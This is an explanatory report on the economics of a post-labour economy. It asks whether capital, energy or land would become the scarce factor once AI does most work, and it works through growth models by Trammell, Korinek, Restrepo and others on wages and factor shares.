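# Energy, Capital and Who Owns Them in a Post-Labour Economy

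## What a post-labour economy is and what could be scarce in it

A post-labour economy is one in which machines can do essentially all paid work, so wages are a negligible share of income. The term has entered formal economics. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models the point at which savings from machine income can pay for further automation without workers' savings. The post-labour economy is a premise to reason from, not a forecast. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recommended this approach in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Economists have a poor record at forecasting, so Imas would rather suppose that wages have fallen to zero as a share of income and ask what could have caused it.

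People in a post-labour economy would live mainly on income from things they own or on transfers from others. This raises the questions of which input is still scarce once labour is not, who owns it, and how policy could spread access to it. The usual candidates are capital (machines, chips, power plants) and energy, along with the natural resources needed to produce it.

This report discusses scarcity before ownership because who owns a resource matters for incomes only if the resource earns a substantial share of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this adds very little to American income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. If chips earned as little as carrots do, their ownership would hardly affect incomes either.

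### The basic terms

A factor of production is an input that earns income for its owner. In a barber shop, the barber's hours are labour, the chair and scissors are capital, and the plot under the shop is land. Investment can increase the amount of capital but not land area or incoming sunlight, so the last two are fixed factors. AI is hard to classify as labour or capital because it does a worker's job, but somebody can buy, own and copy it. Edhan and Hellman call it "artificial labour", meaning that it is like labour in production and like capital in ownership. When the question is who gets the income, AI and the stock of chips and data centres that runs it (compute) count as capital, because the income goes to their owners.

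The marginal product of an input is what one more unit adds to output when everything else stays the same. A third hammer, for example, adds little to a carpenter's output. In competitive markets, pay for both workers and machines roughly follows marginal product.

Factor shares are the fractions of income that go to workers, owners of capital and owners of natural resources. If a barber shop takes in 100 dollars and pays 60 to its barbers, 35 to whoever owns the equipment and 5 for the land, the labour share is 60 per cent, the capital share 35 and the resource share 5. These figures are invented but close to the real ones for whole economies. Patel puts the labour share at about 60 per cent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), puts the natural resource share below 5 per cent and not appreciably rising.

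A normal return is the minimum an investor must expect in order to invest, and rent is income above what is needed to bring an input into use. If an owner would run an ice-cream van for as little as 30,000 dollars a year but earns 80,000 because it has the only pitch on the beach, 50,000 dollars of that income is rent. A government could tax away most of the rent and the owner would still run the van.

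The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is high for butter and margarine and close to zero for left and right shoes. It is defined as the percentage by which users shift the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and an input that becomes more plentiful takes a larger share of income. If it is below one, they are gross complements, and the more plentiful input takes a smaller share. Trammell illustrates this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. If they all dig new wells until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it, because the price falls by a larger factor than the quantity grows.

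The effect of capital growth on the capital share depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In the standard formula with constant σ, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is proportional to (K/L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where K is capital and L is labour. If the capital share starts at 40 per cent and capital per worker grows tenfold, the share rises to about 68 per cent when σ = 2 but falls to about 6 per cent when σ = 0.5.

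The past looks like the second case. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found very robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least for the United States. The post-labour premise is in effect that AI and robots will push the elasticity well above one. Economists use models of full automation to work out what would follow.

### Three meanings of worthless labour

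"AI will make labour worthless" can mean that the wage is zero, that the wage is below the cost of living, or that labour's share of income nears zero while wages stay positive. One of these can be true without the others.

A zero wage is the hardest outcome to reach. Suppose a machine can do an hour of somebody's work for two dollars. That person can still sell the hour for slightly less than two dollars. The wage reaches zero only if the machine's work is free, or if the supervision, space and mistakes that come with employing a person cost more than the work is worth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies similar logic to a world where compute can do all economically valuable work. Wages there converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, meaning what that compute could have earned doing something else.

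Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, describes the danger that wages could fall too low to live on, as two dollars an hour would be in a rich country. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, add that living standards could rise sharply even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income. The three run an automation company, so they have a stake in this optimistic view, but their reasoning is sound for anyone who owns assets or receives transfers, though not for people who have neither. Living costs could also rise: if demand from machines raises the price of land and electricity, food and housing become more expensive, and even a wage that hasn't fallen may no longer cover them.

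Labour's share of income can fall almost to zero while wages hold steady. In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes and their outputs add up. If a worker earns 50,000 dollars and machines earn another 50,000 per worker, the labour share is one half. If machine income then grows a thousandfold, the worker still earns 50,000 dollars, but the labour share falls to about 0.1 per cent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a similar result from Restrepo's model, in which total wages are at least as high as they were before AI could do everything, while labour's share of output converges to zero.

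Trammell and Korinek list scenarios in which the labour share goes to zero while wages soar, stagnate or also go to zero, depending on the assumptions. In these scenarios, wages go to zero when machines replace people perfectly and a natural resource is in limited supply, so what is scarce affects workers as well as owners.

There is some evidence that wages can already rise while the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This finding applies to economies that pay out most of their income as wages, not to those with a labour share near zero. In their model, wages peak at a labour share that depends on the amount of capital per worker, and if the share falls further, wages fall too. History also offers examples of a high labour share with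 low wages, since a poor farming economy can pay most of its income to workers who barely eat.

Edhan and Hellman show that total labour income can shrink because fewer people work, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. The average wage can therefore look healthy even when many people earn nothing.

### People as the scarce input

The post-labour premise requires only that the labour share vanish, but there is a serious objection even to this. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas proposes that human involvement could be scarce in an automated economy. Starbucks increasingly automated its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. In the interview with Patel, Imas also described an experiment in which people paid real money for art prints. They valued a unique print much more highly when a person had made it than when AI had. When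 they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. If people spend enough of their growing wealth on services that involve people, the labour share stays up and there is no post-labour economy.

Trammell answered by imagining a Mongolian economist in the distant past, who might have expected people to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and then spend all their money on singers. Instead, new kinds of goods kept appearing, and the share of spending that went to singers stayed negligible. Trammell's central prediction is that this will continue, though he grants that it may not.

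Neither economist has the data to settle the matter, because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved in each job. A post-labour economy exists only if Trammell is right, in which case the scarce input must be capital or something in nature.

### Why "energy or capital" is not a clean choice

A solar farm produces electricity by combining capital (panels, inverters and cables) with fixed factors (sunlight and land). A gas plant likewise combines capital (the turbine) with a natural resource (the gas in the ground). Energy is a flow that capital captures, so a shortage of energy may really be a shortage of capital.

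Energy is scarce at present mostly because there is too little equipment to capture it and too few lines to carry the power. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Plants and grids are slow to build, so this kind of shortage can last for years, but investment eventually ends it. A shortage of the resource itself, such as suitable land or fuel in the ground, is permanent.

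The two shortages enrich different people. While plants are slow to build, owners of existing plants and grid connections collect rent, which competition reduces to a normal return as new plants open. If land is the limit, landowners collect the rent, and competitors can't build more land to bring it down. Trammell remarks that the price of a median US house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and suggests land could eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

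Compute raises the same difficulty. Patel observed that an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out. Factories can make more chips, so compute is scarce capital. We cannot tell from the high rental price alone how long the scarcity will last.

### The binding constraint, now and later

The binding constraint is the input that adds the most value per extra dollar spent on it. Suppose a company could spend another million dollars on chips and gain 1.2 million dollars of output, or spend it on grid connections and gain 5 million, because finished racks are sitting idle without power. Grid connections are the binding constraint, even if the company spends many times more on chips overall. As it buys more connections, each new one adds less, until another input becomes the binding constraint.

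Fixed factors need a slightly different test, because no amount of spending can add another hectare of sunlit land. The nearest equivalent is to get more out of the existing land, by using better panels or building on worse sites, and this tends to cost more as the easy improvements run out.

Over the next decade, the binding constraint could well be whatever takes longest to build. In the long run, construction time stops mattering, and the constraint is either capital in general, if saving limits how fast machines can multiply, or a fixed factor. This fits the estimates Trammell and Korinek report, in which the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is often much less than one over short horizons and rises significantly over longer ones. For example, a factory that can't do without electricity next month can replace its motors with more efficient ones within ten years.

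In fixed-factor models, a resource that stays a gross complement eventually limits all growth, and nearly all income goes to its owners. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, citing resources' share of income, which is under 5 per cent. They also suggest that the share has stayed low only because people kept developing technology that uses resources more efficiently. Today's small share is therefore weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many machines.

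### How far AI is from the premise

Most income still goes to workers in late 2026. AI is well on the way to the premise of a post-labour economy in computer work that a machine can check, but further from it elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts that length at roughly a working week. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that varying the treatment of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic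 error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. Models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none good enough to use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of task length with data on work inside OpenAI and Google and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long, at an 80 per cent success rate. Physical work is a separate hurdle, and Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as slower.

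### What each kind of evidence can show

Growth models show what follows from a given elasticity or fixed factor, but not which elasticity the future economy will have. Physical estimates give the maximum energy supply and the minimum energy that machine work needs, but not how soon anyone will build the power plants. Prices and waiting times show what is scarce today, but it is hard to tell from a high price whether the shortage will last five years or for ever.

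Ownership records show who would collect the income if present holdings carried over. Tax theory helps separate the rent a government can take from the normal return it has to leave untaxed. The evidence on policies that spread access comes from public wealth funds (pools of assets that a state owns for its people), share distributions and energy allowances. It shows what governments have managed to pay out and sustain, though in economies where most households could also count on a wage.

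## Growth models in which capital becomes the scarce factor

In most production today, capital and labour are complements. A delivery firm with ten vans and one driver gains little from an eleventh van but a great deal from a second driver. In growth models that assume this, adding capital lowers its return and raises wages.

How far this goes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In an economy with one worker and K units of capital, the standard constant-elasticity formula with equal weights on the two inputs gives output of 2K/(K + 1) when σ = 0.5 and (½√K + ½)² when σ = 2. The return in the table is what one more unit of capital adds to yearly output.

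| Units of capital | Return, σ = 0.5 | Wage, σ = 0.5 | Capital share, σ = 0.5 | Return, σ = 2 | Wage, σ = 2 | Capital share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 9 | 2% | 1.62 | 10% | 33% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1.96 | 1% | 27.5% | 2.75 | 91% |

When σ = 0.5, output per worker can never exceed 2, and capital stops growing well before output reaches that limit. If machines lose 10 per cent of their value a year and savers require a 4 per cent return, nobody adds capital once its return before depreciation falls below 14 per cent, which happens at about 2.8 units of capital per worker. Further growth has to come from technology that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek put the rate of that improvement in the developed world at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

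When σ = 2, the return on capital falls towards 25 per cent but never below it. Adding more machines is therefore always profitable, so capital and its share of income keep growing, even though the wage rises too.

### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every job, output becomes Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one machine and one worker produce in a year. As machines multiply, the workers' share of output becomes negligible and output is close to AK, which economists call the AK model. The millionth machine adds as much as the first, so the amount of capital still limits output however much of it there is.

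Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use illustrative values of A = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. Savers in their model reinvest 56 per cent of output, and the economy grows by 18 per cent a year without any new inventions. With the same machines and a saving rate of 25 per cent, growth would be only 2.5 per cent. If A itself keeps rising, growth speeds up, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

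For output to be fully AK, machines have to do everything along the supply chain, including mining and repairs. Today's economy is far from that. Trammell told Patel that capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics across the whole supply chain. Trammell and Korinek also find that economic growth is not accelerating and that information technology's share of the capital stock is not rising sharply.

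This can change even if robots never become cheap. If a machine that can do all work is possible at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising as they have for two centuries, wages will eventually exceed that cost. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth and a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point, even if AI progress is slower than people now expect.

Owners of capital in an AK economy would receive nearly all income, but not necessarily an unusually high return on each dollar invested. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns while it is scarce, which could perhaps be a long time. Once investors have built enough, compute earns the same return as any other capital.

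### The threshold at which labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh model the transition from today's economy to full automation. They divide all work into small tasks that complement each other, and rank them by how much computation they take. People can do every task, but machines can do only those that take the least computation, which make up a fraction Φ of the total.

Firms spread their capital over the tasks machines can do and put their workers on the rest. As long as each machine task gets more capital than each human task gets labour, labour is scarcer and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. This holds until Φ, the share of tasks machines can do, reaches K/(K + L). With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent of tasks. Past it, there are too many workers for the tasks only people can do, so some take work that machines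 could do just as well, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Output is then A(K + L), which is the AK model with workers counted as extra machines.

Wages begin to fall before the threshold. Automating another task raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and σ = 0.2, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent over the next few percentage points of automation.

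More capital raises the threshold, so the outcome for workers depends on whether saving adds capital fast enough to keep up with automation. In one case, some tasks always remain for people, but fewer each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages then grow fastest if the number of remaining tasks falls by 9 per cent a year. If it falls by more than 18 per cent a year, capital can't keep up and wages collapse. If machines can do everything by a fixed date, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation with full automation after five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI automates a large block of tasks quickly, then the remaining hard ones slowly. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around year nine, because capital has caught up.

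How far wages would collapse is much less certain than why. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same historical data fit production formulas that imply very different wages after full automation, so we can't use those data to predict how low wages would settle.

### Restrepo's model, step by step

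Restrepo starts from the assumption that compute can do every kind of work and that the amount of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work, the quantity done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Developing AGI means that α is finite for everything. Restrepo applies this even to therapy, on the grounds that an AI therapist who is always available and never tired could make up for the missing human touch, at a high cost in compute. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy. That choice matters for the question of what is scarce, because energy can't run short in this model while chips are plentiful.

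Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when there is ever more of that work or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too.

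Compute eventually takes on all bottleneck work, meaning the work that growth requires. If only people did logistics while compute did everything else, output would grow every year but the number of people moving it would not, and goods would pile up in warehouses. Moving some compute into logistics would then be worthwhile. Comparative advantage favours each side specialising in what it does relatively best, but when one side is big enough, it ends up producing some of everything that growth requires.

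People still have work in this economy, and they do whatever saves the most compute. Imagine ten people who can either translate, which takes 2 units of compute per person to replace, or nurse, which takes 50. All ten should nurse. Restrepo calls the 50 units a person's compute-equivalent units. If the economy has 1,000 units of actual compute, the ten nurses free up another 500, so it can produce as much as an economy with 1,500 units and no workers. With constant returns to scale, output is proportional to that total:

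Y = A × (compute + compute-equivalent units of all workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work that only people do adds a separate term, which is smaller than the compute needed to replace those workers.

Before AGI, the economy needs both compute and labour, so more compute makes each worker more productive. After AGI, compute and labour add to output independently, so another data centre raises output by the same amount however many people work.

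A nurse frees 50 units of compute and each unit produces A, so the nurse earns 50A. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead. In general, the wage is the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute a person replaces. People in supplementary work earn less than this, since otherwise it would be worth automating their work.

If compute grows from 1,000 units to 100,000, the nurse's wage is still 50A, but labour's share of output drops from 33 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Better software also lowers labour's share without changing the wage. If every kind of work needs half as much compute, a nurse replaces only 25 units instead of 50, but each unit produces twice as much.

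### The bound on the labour share

Since no worker earns more than the value of the compute they replace, labour's share of output can't exceed

compute-equivalent units of all workers ÷ (compute + compute-equivalent units of all workers)

Restrepo quantifies this using estimates of the human brain's computing speed, most of which fall between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Eight billion people at 10^16 operations a second come to 8 × 10^25. If machines performed 10^27 operations a second, the labour share would be at most 8 × 10^25 ÷ (10^27 + 8 × 10^25), or about 7 per cent. At 10^29, it would be at most about 0.08 per cent.

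The result is sensitive to the estimate for the brain:

| Operations per person per second | Highest labour share with 10^27 of machine compute | Highest labour share with 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 10^16 | 7% | 0.08% |
| 10^18 | 89% | 7% |

Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, enough to match only 100,000 brains at 10^16 each, so the bound has no effect yet. Trammell and Korinek use the lower estimate of 10^15 per brain and a newer count of chips. They calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, which is equivalent to 10^22 operations a second. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, it would reach 10^27 in about 14 years and 10^29 in about 19, if chip factories and power supplies could keep up.

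The number of operations a brain performs is also a crude estimate of the compute needed to replace a worker. A program can fill in a tax return with far less computation than an accountant's brain uses, while a robot nurse might need far more than a human nurse's brain. Errors in the estimate mostly affect when labour's share becomes negligible, because if compute grows without limit, the share approaches zero for any finite estimate.

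### Whether workers end up poorer

Restrepo's result that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level rests on a thought experiment. If 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as they did before, they would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. Production in a competitive economy is already efficient, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore be earning at least as much now as they did before AGI.

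The argument covers workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose. This is especially likely if the pace of software progress limits automation. Compute is then plentiful, so firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible, and a worker's pay drops suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. If a shortage of compute limits automation instead, wages change gradually.

The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy in limited supply, people in the AGI-free zone have to bid for it against the AI economy, and total wages can fall. Restrepo answers that wages and land income combined would still rise, because people own the land too, but workers who own no land could still lose income.

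Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but never fall below their old level in Restrepo's, mainly because the models have different starting points. Restrepo's workers begin with no compute and produce everything by themselves, so they lose nothing when AGI arrives. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers begin with plenty of capital that makes their labour more valuable, and automation creates other uses for that capital.

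Trammell and Korinek work through a case of this second kind. Carpenters need vans and saws. If robots become a better investment, investors put their money into robots, and carpenters have less equipment to work with. When a third of the income in the human part of the economy goes to the owners of equipment, making robots four times as efficient halves the wage, unless the carpenters' own productivity rises to compensate. Workers today use a lot of equipment, so they are more like the carpenters than like Restrepo's workers.

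Wages can also do much better than this. Trammell and Korinek compare robots whose strengths differ from people's to immigrants whose skills differ from those of natives. Some natives lose, but natives' total wages rise. In their simplest model, even a slight complementarity between people and machines makes wages grow quickly, because there are so many machines.

### Whether capital can grow without limit

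All these results depend on capital continuing to grow, and the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that it would. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) responds to an essay by Trammell and Patel, who predict that the capital share will rise to 100 per cent. Albrecht sees only two ways for the labour share to fall to zero. Either machines replace people perfectly and labour becomes worthless, or labour keeps some value but capital grows without limit and makes that value negligible by comparison.

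The route in which labour becomes worthless is weaker than it looks. Albrecht argues that firms would switch entirely to robots that did a job 1 per cent more cheaply than people, but that people could compete by accepting 1 per cent less pay. Even if machines could substitute perfectly for people, labour's share of income would fall to zero only if machines came to vastly outnumber people. Both routes therefore depend on capital growing.

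Capital can grow without limit only if the annual return on each new machine always exceeds the return savers require for waiting plus the machine's yearly loss of value. Albrecht puts this required return at 3 to 5 per cent. AI equipment becomes obsolete quickly, and if it loses 30 per cent of its value a year, the return on a new machine must stay above about 33 per cent. Each machine would then have to produce enough to cover its replacement cost in about three years, however many machines already existed.

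If it can't, investment eventually stops. In the σ = 2 economy from the first table, this happens at about nine units of capital, when the return has fallen to 33 per cent. The capital share settles near 75 per cent and workers keep the other quarter. Albrecht thinks the world could spend a long time in a state like this, with labour much less important than today but far from irrelevant. But with Korinek and Suh's value for A, each machine produces half its cost every year. That is above the 33 per cent hurdle, and the economy still grows by about 8 per cent a year. Nobody knows what A would be for robots that build robots, so the calculation doesn't show which outcome to expect.

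The 33 per cent figure also overstates the problem, because obsolescence is a by-product of progress. A chip loses value when next year's chip does the same work for less. Suppose a chip costs 100 dollars and has to earn 33 dollars in its first year. If an equally good chip costs 70 dollars a year later, it only has to earn about 23. The progress that makes chips obsolete therefore also lowers the amount each unit of computing power has to earn, and if progress stops, so does obsolescence. The rise in H100 rents also shows that old chips don't always lose value as fast as Albrecht assumes, at least during a shortage.

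The blogger Zvi objects in *Dos Capital* that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital can replace labour once it has already done so. This is a fair reply to doubts about σ, since a post-labour economy assumes full replacement. But the hurdle remains, because even robots that can do everything will stop multiplying if each new one costs more than it earns.

### Whether the result is a knife-edge

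Albrecht reports that Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, reaches much the same conclusion, that a zero labour share is a knife-edge result. Such a result holds only if some quantity has exactly the right value. In remarks quoted by Zvi, Krier adds that predictions about the far future depend on many assumptions, and that changing any of them could change the outcome.

Krier's charge is wrong in the strict sense, because the conditions can be met across broad ranges of values. In the constant-elasticity formula, the labour share goes to zero for any σ above one, as long as the return on capital stays above the hurdle. With σ = 2 and equal weights, any hurdle below 25 per cent meets that condition. But Krier's wider point stands, because the conditions must hold at every level of capital, including levels thousands of times higher than economists have observed.

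The distribution of income would also be much the same with a labour share of 3 per cent as with a share of zero, but very different with a share of 25 per cent. The most developed objection to the prediction of a very low share is that people will keep paying for work done by other people.

### Human services as the exception

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes the economist on two cases in which the capital share goes to zero, contrary to the usual prediction. In the first, capital and labour are complements for as long as the economy serves humans, so a very large supply of capital makes it nearly worthless. In the second, AGI in effect copies people, and capital becomes as abundant and free as air. Marginal Revolution presents this as a thought experiment rather than a prediction. Zvi notes that the wage would also be zero in the second case, because a worker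 can't charge for what a machine does for free. The first case is the serious one, and whether it holds depends on what people want to buy.

Imas has the most detailed account of what that might be. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, increasingly services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects spending to move to what the essay calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. Examples include teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality, and such sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

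The art-print experiment is the most direct evidence for a preference of this kind. In Imas's written account, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. The difference is large, but the maker's identity matters unusually much in art, so patients may not feel the same way about a blood test.

Imas claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, and allows that it may shrink. People often take the claim to be stronger than this.

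Trammell takes the argument seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It begins with an example in which a mild taste for human services is enough to save the labour share. A person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten points of satisfaction and human services only one. Now hold L at 1 and let K grow. At K = 1, labour gets about 9 per cent of spending. At K = 5 it gets 52 per cent, and at K = 10 it gets 99 per cent. People have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while an evening with a human musician is worth as much as ever.

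Standard growth models have a single output, so if machines can make more machines, they can also make more of everything people want. Trammell and Korinek describe an exception, in which machines build machines but consumer goods still need people. Consumption then grows quickly and the labour share stays constant, but only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods is exactly one.

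Despite the example, Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero. As in the story of the Mongolian economist, the list of goods changes. If the only soft drinks were Coke and 7Up, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit, Coke's share of spending would rise. But companies invented hundreds of other drinks, and the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today. Superintelligent machines would be very good at inventing new products, and would make most of them without human labour.

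Trammell's other main argument is that human services take up time customers could spend on something else. Some people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber and wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free. As machine-made entertainment, meals and travel improve, customers give up more by spending an hour with a human provider, so human services could become unattractive at any price.

Both economists cite a study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would predict. Yet the American labour share fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating new uses for capital. Imas replies that the past is an unreliable guide, because most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods over factory-made ones, and their choices might change once everyone can afford both.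 That could be true, but the evidence so far favours Trammell, because the preference for labour-intensive goods has existed all along and the effect of technology has outweighed it.

Even if people tire of machine-made goods, they need not spend their money on human workers instead. The Forethought essay lists other things that would stay scarce, including natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Neither these nor human performers dominate the economy today. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent. If people spend most of their money on something like beaches or ore, the labour share still goes to zero, but the income goes to the owners of those resources rather than the owners of machines.

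## Growth models in which energy or land becomes the scarce factor

In the AK model, a thousand times as many machines produce a thousand times as much. Output can't keep rising in proportion to the number of machines if every machine also needs something that investment can't increase, such as land or sunlight. Korinek and Suh therefore add a fixed factor to their model, which could also be physical space or the rare minerals used in chips. They suggest that in the very long run it may be matter or, equivalently, energy.

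Some growth models of AI treat these limits only roughly. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, captures energy supply only in part. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving starts from the AK model and notes that the size of any takeoff also depends on whether land, energy or materials become scarce enough to limit growth.

### A hundred times as many machines

Suppose machines do all the work, and production needs capital K and a fixed factor F, such as sunlit land. F's owners start with 5 per cent of income, which is roughly the upper limit for natural resources today. Capital then grows 100-fold while F stays the same. The outcome depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between capital and F:

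Y = [0.95 K^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.05 F^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K, F and Y all start at 1. When σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.95/K + 0.05/F). If K rises to 100 while F stays at 1, output is 1/(0.0095 + 0.05), or about 17. The income shares are proportional to the two terms in the denominator, so F earns 0.05/0.0595, or 84 per cent, of income. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, Y = K^0.95 × F^0.05, and the shares never change.

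| Elasticity σ | Output | F's share of income | Return on each unit of capital | Income from each unit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17-fold | 84% | falls by 97% | 280-fold |
| 1 | 79-fold | 5% | falls by 21% | 79-fold |
| 2 | 91-fold | 0.5% | falls by 5% | 10-fold |

When σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, because extra machines have almost no land left to work with. With 100 times as many machines, owners of capital earn less than three times their starting income. The owners of F get richer in every row, even when σ = 2 and their share of income falls to a tenth of its starting level.

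Investors would probably never build that many machines in the first case. Suppose a machine at first earns half its cost each year, and investors stop once the return drops to 14 per cent, which just covers 10 per cent wear and a 4 per cent required return. When σ = 0.5, they stop after capital has grown about 19-fold. Output is then ten times its starting level, and F earns half of all income. When σ = 1, they stop only after capital has grown about a hundred billion-fold. When σ = 2, they never stop, because the return never falls below 47 per cent.

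A fixed factor with a 5 per cent share can therefore limit growth slightly or almost completely. The starting share is the same in all three rows, so we can't use it to work out which row applies. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit will bind soon, but they think it would be optimistic to expect no drag from resources at all, so they concentrate on the Cobb-Douglas case as a compromise. Measured elasticities for energy help only a little, because they come from economies with nowhere near 100 times as many machines as today.

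### Getting more out of the fixed factor

Better technology can also make F more productive. Doubling the efficiency of solar panels has the same effect as doubling the land they stand on. Suppose σ = 0.5, but each hectare yields ten times as much by the time capital has grown 100-fold. Output then grows 69-fold instead of 17-fold, F's share reaches 34 per cent instead of 84, and the return on capital falls by about half. If each hectare yielded 100 times as much, F's share would stay at 5 per cent.

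Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider an economy in which land is the binding constraint and a gross complement to everything else. As land's share of income rises, land-saving inventions become the most profitable. Eventually all technological progress is land-saving, and its pace sets the economy's growth rate.

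In the Cobb-Douglas case, any kind of technological progress is enough to sustain growth, but growth eventually stops if technology stops improving. Trammell and Korinek show that the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the fixed factor earns 5 per cent of income, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. Today labour is in effect the fixed factor and earns about two thirds of income, so the same progress produces growth of only 1.5 per cent a year.

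Minerals may be easier to economise on than energy. Trammell and Korinek point out that rare-earth metals exist in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so they should not limit growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. A shortage of energy has no similar solution, because a solar panel can't produce more energy than falls on it. Whether energy or land would limit a post-labour economy therefore depends on σ and on how far people can economise on the fixed factor.

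### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

With full automation and a fixed factor F, Korinek and Suh's production formula becomes Y = A(K + L)^α × F^(1 − α), where α is the share of income that doesn't go to F. The wage still equals the return on capital, so it now falls as the number of machines grows. If F's share is 5 per cent, a 100-fold increase in machines lowers the wage by about a fifth, and a billion-fold increase lowers it by about two thirds.

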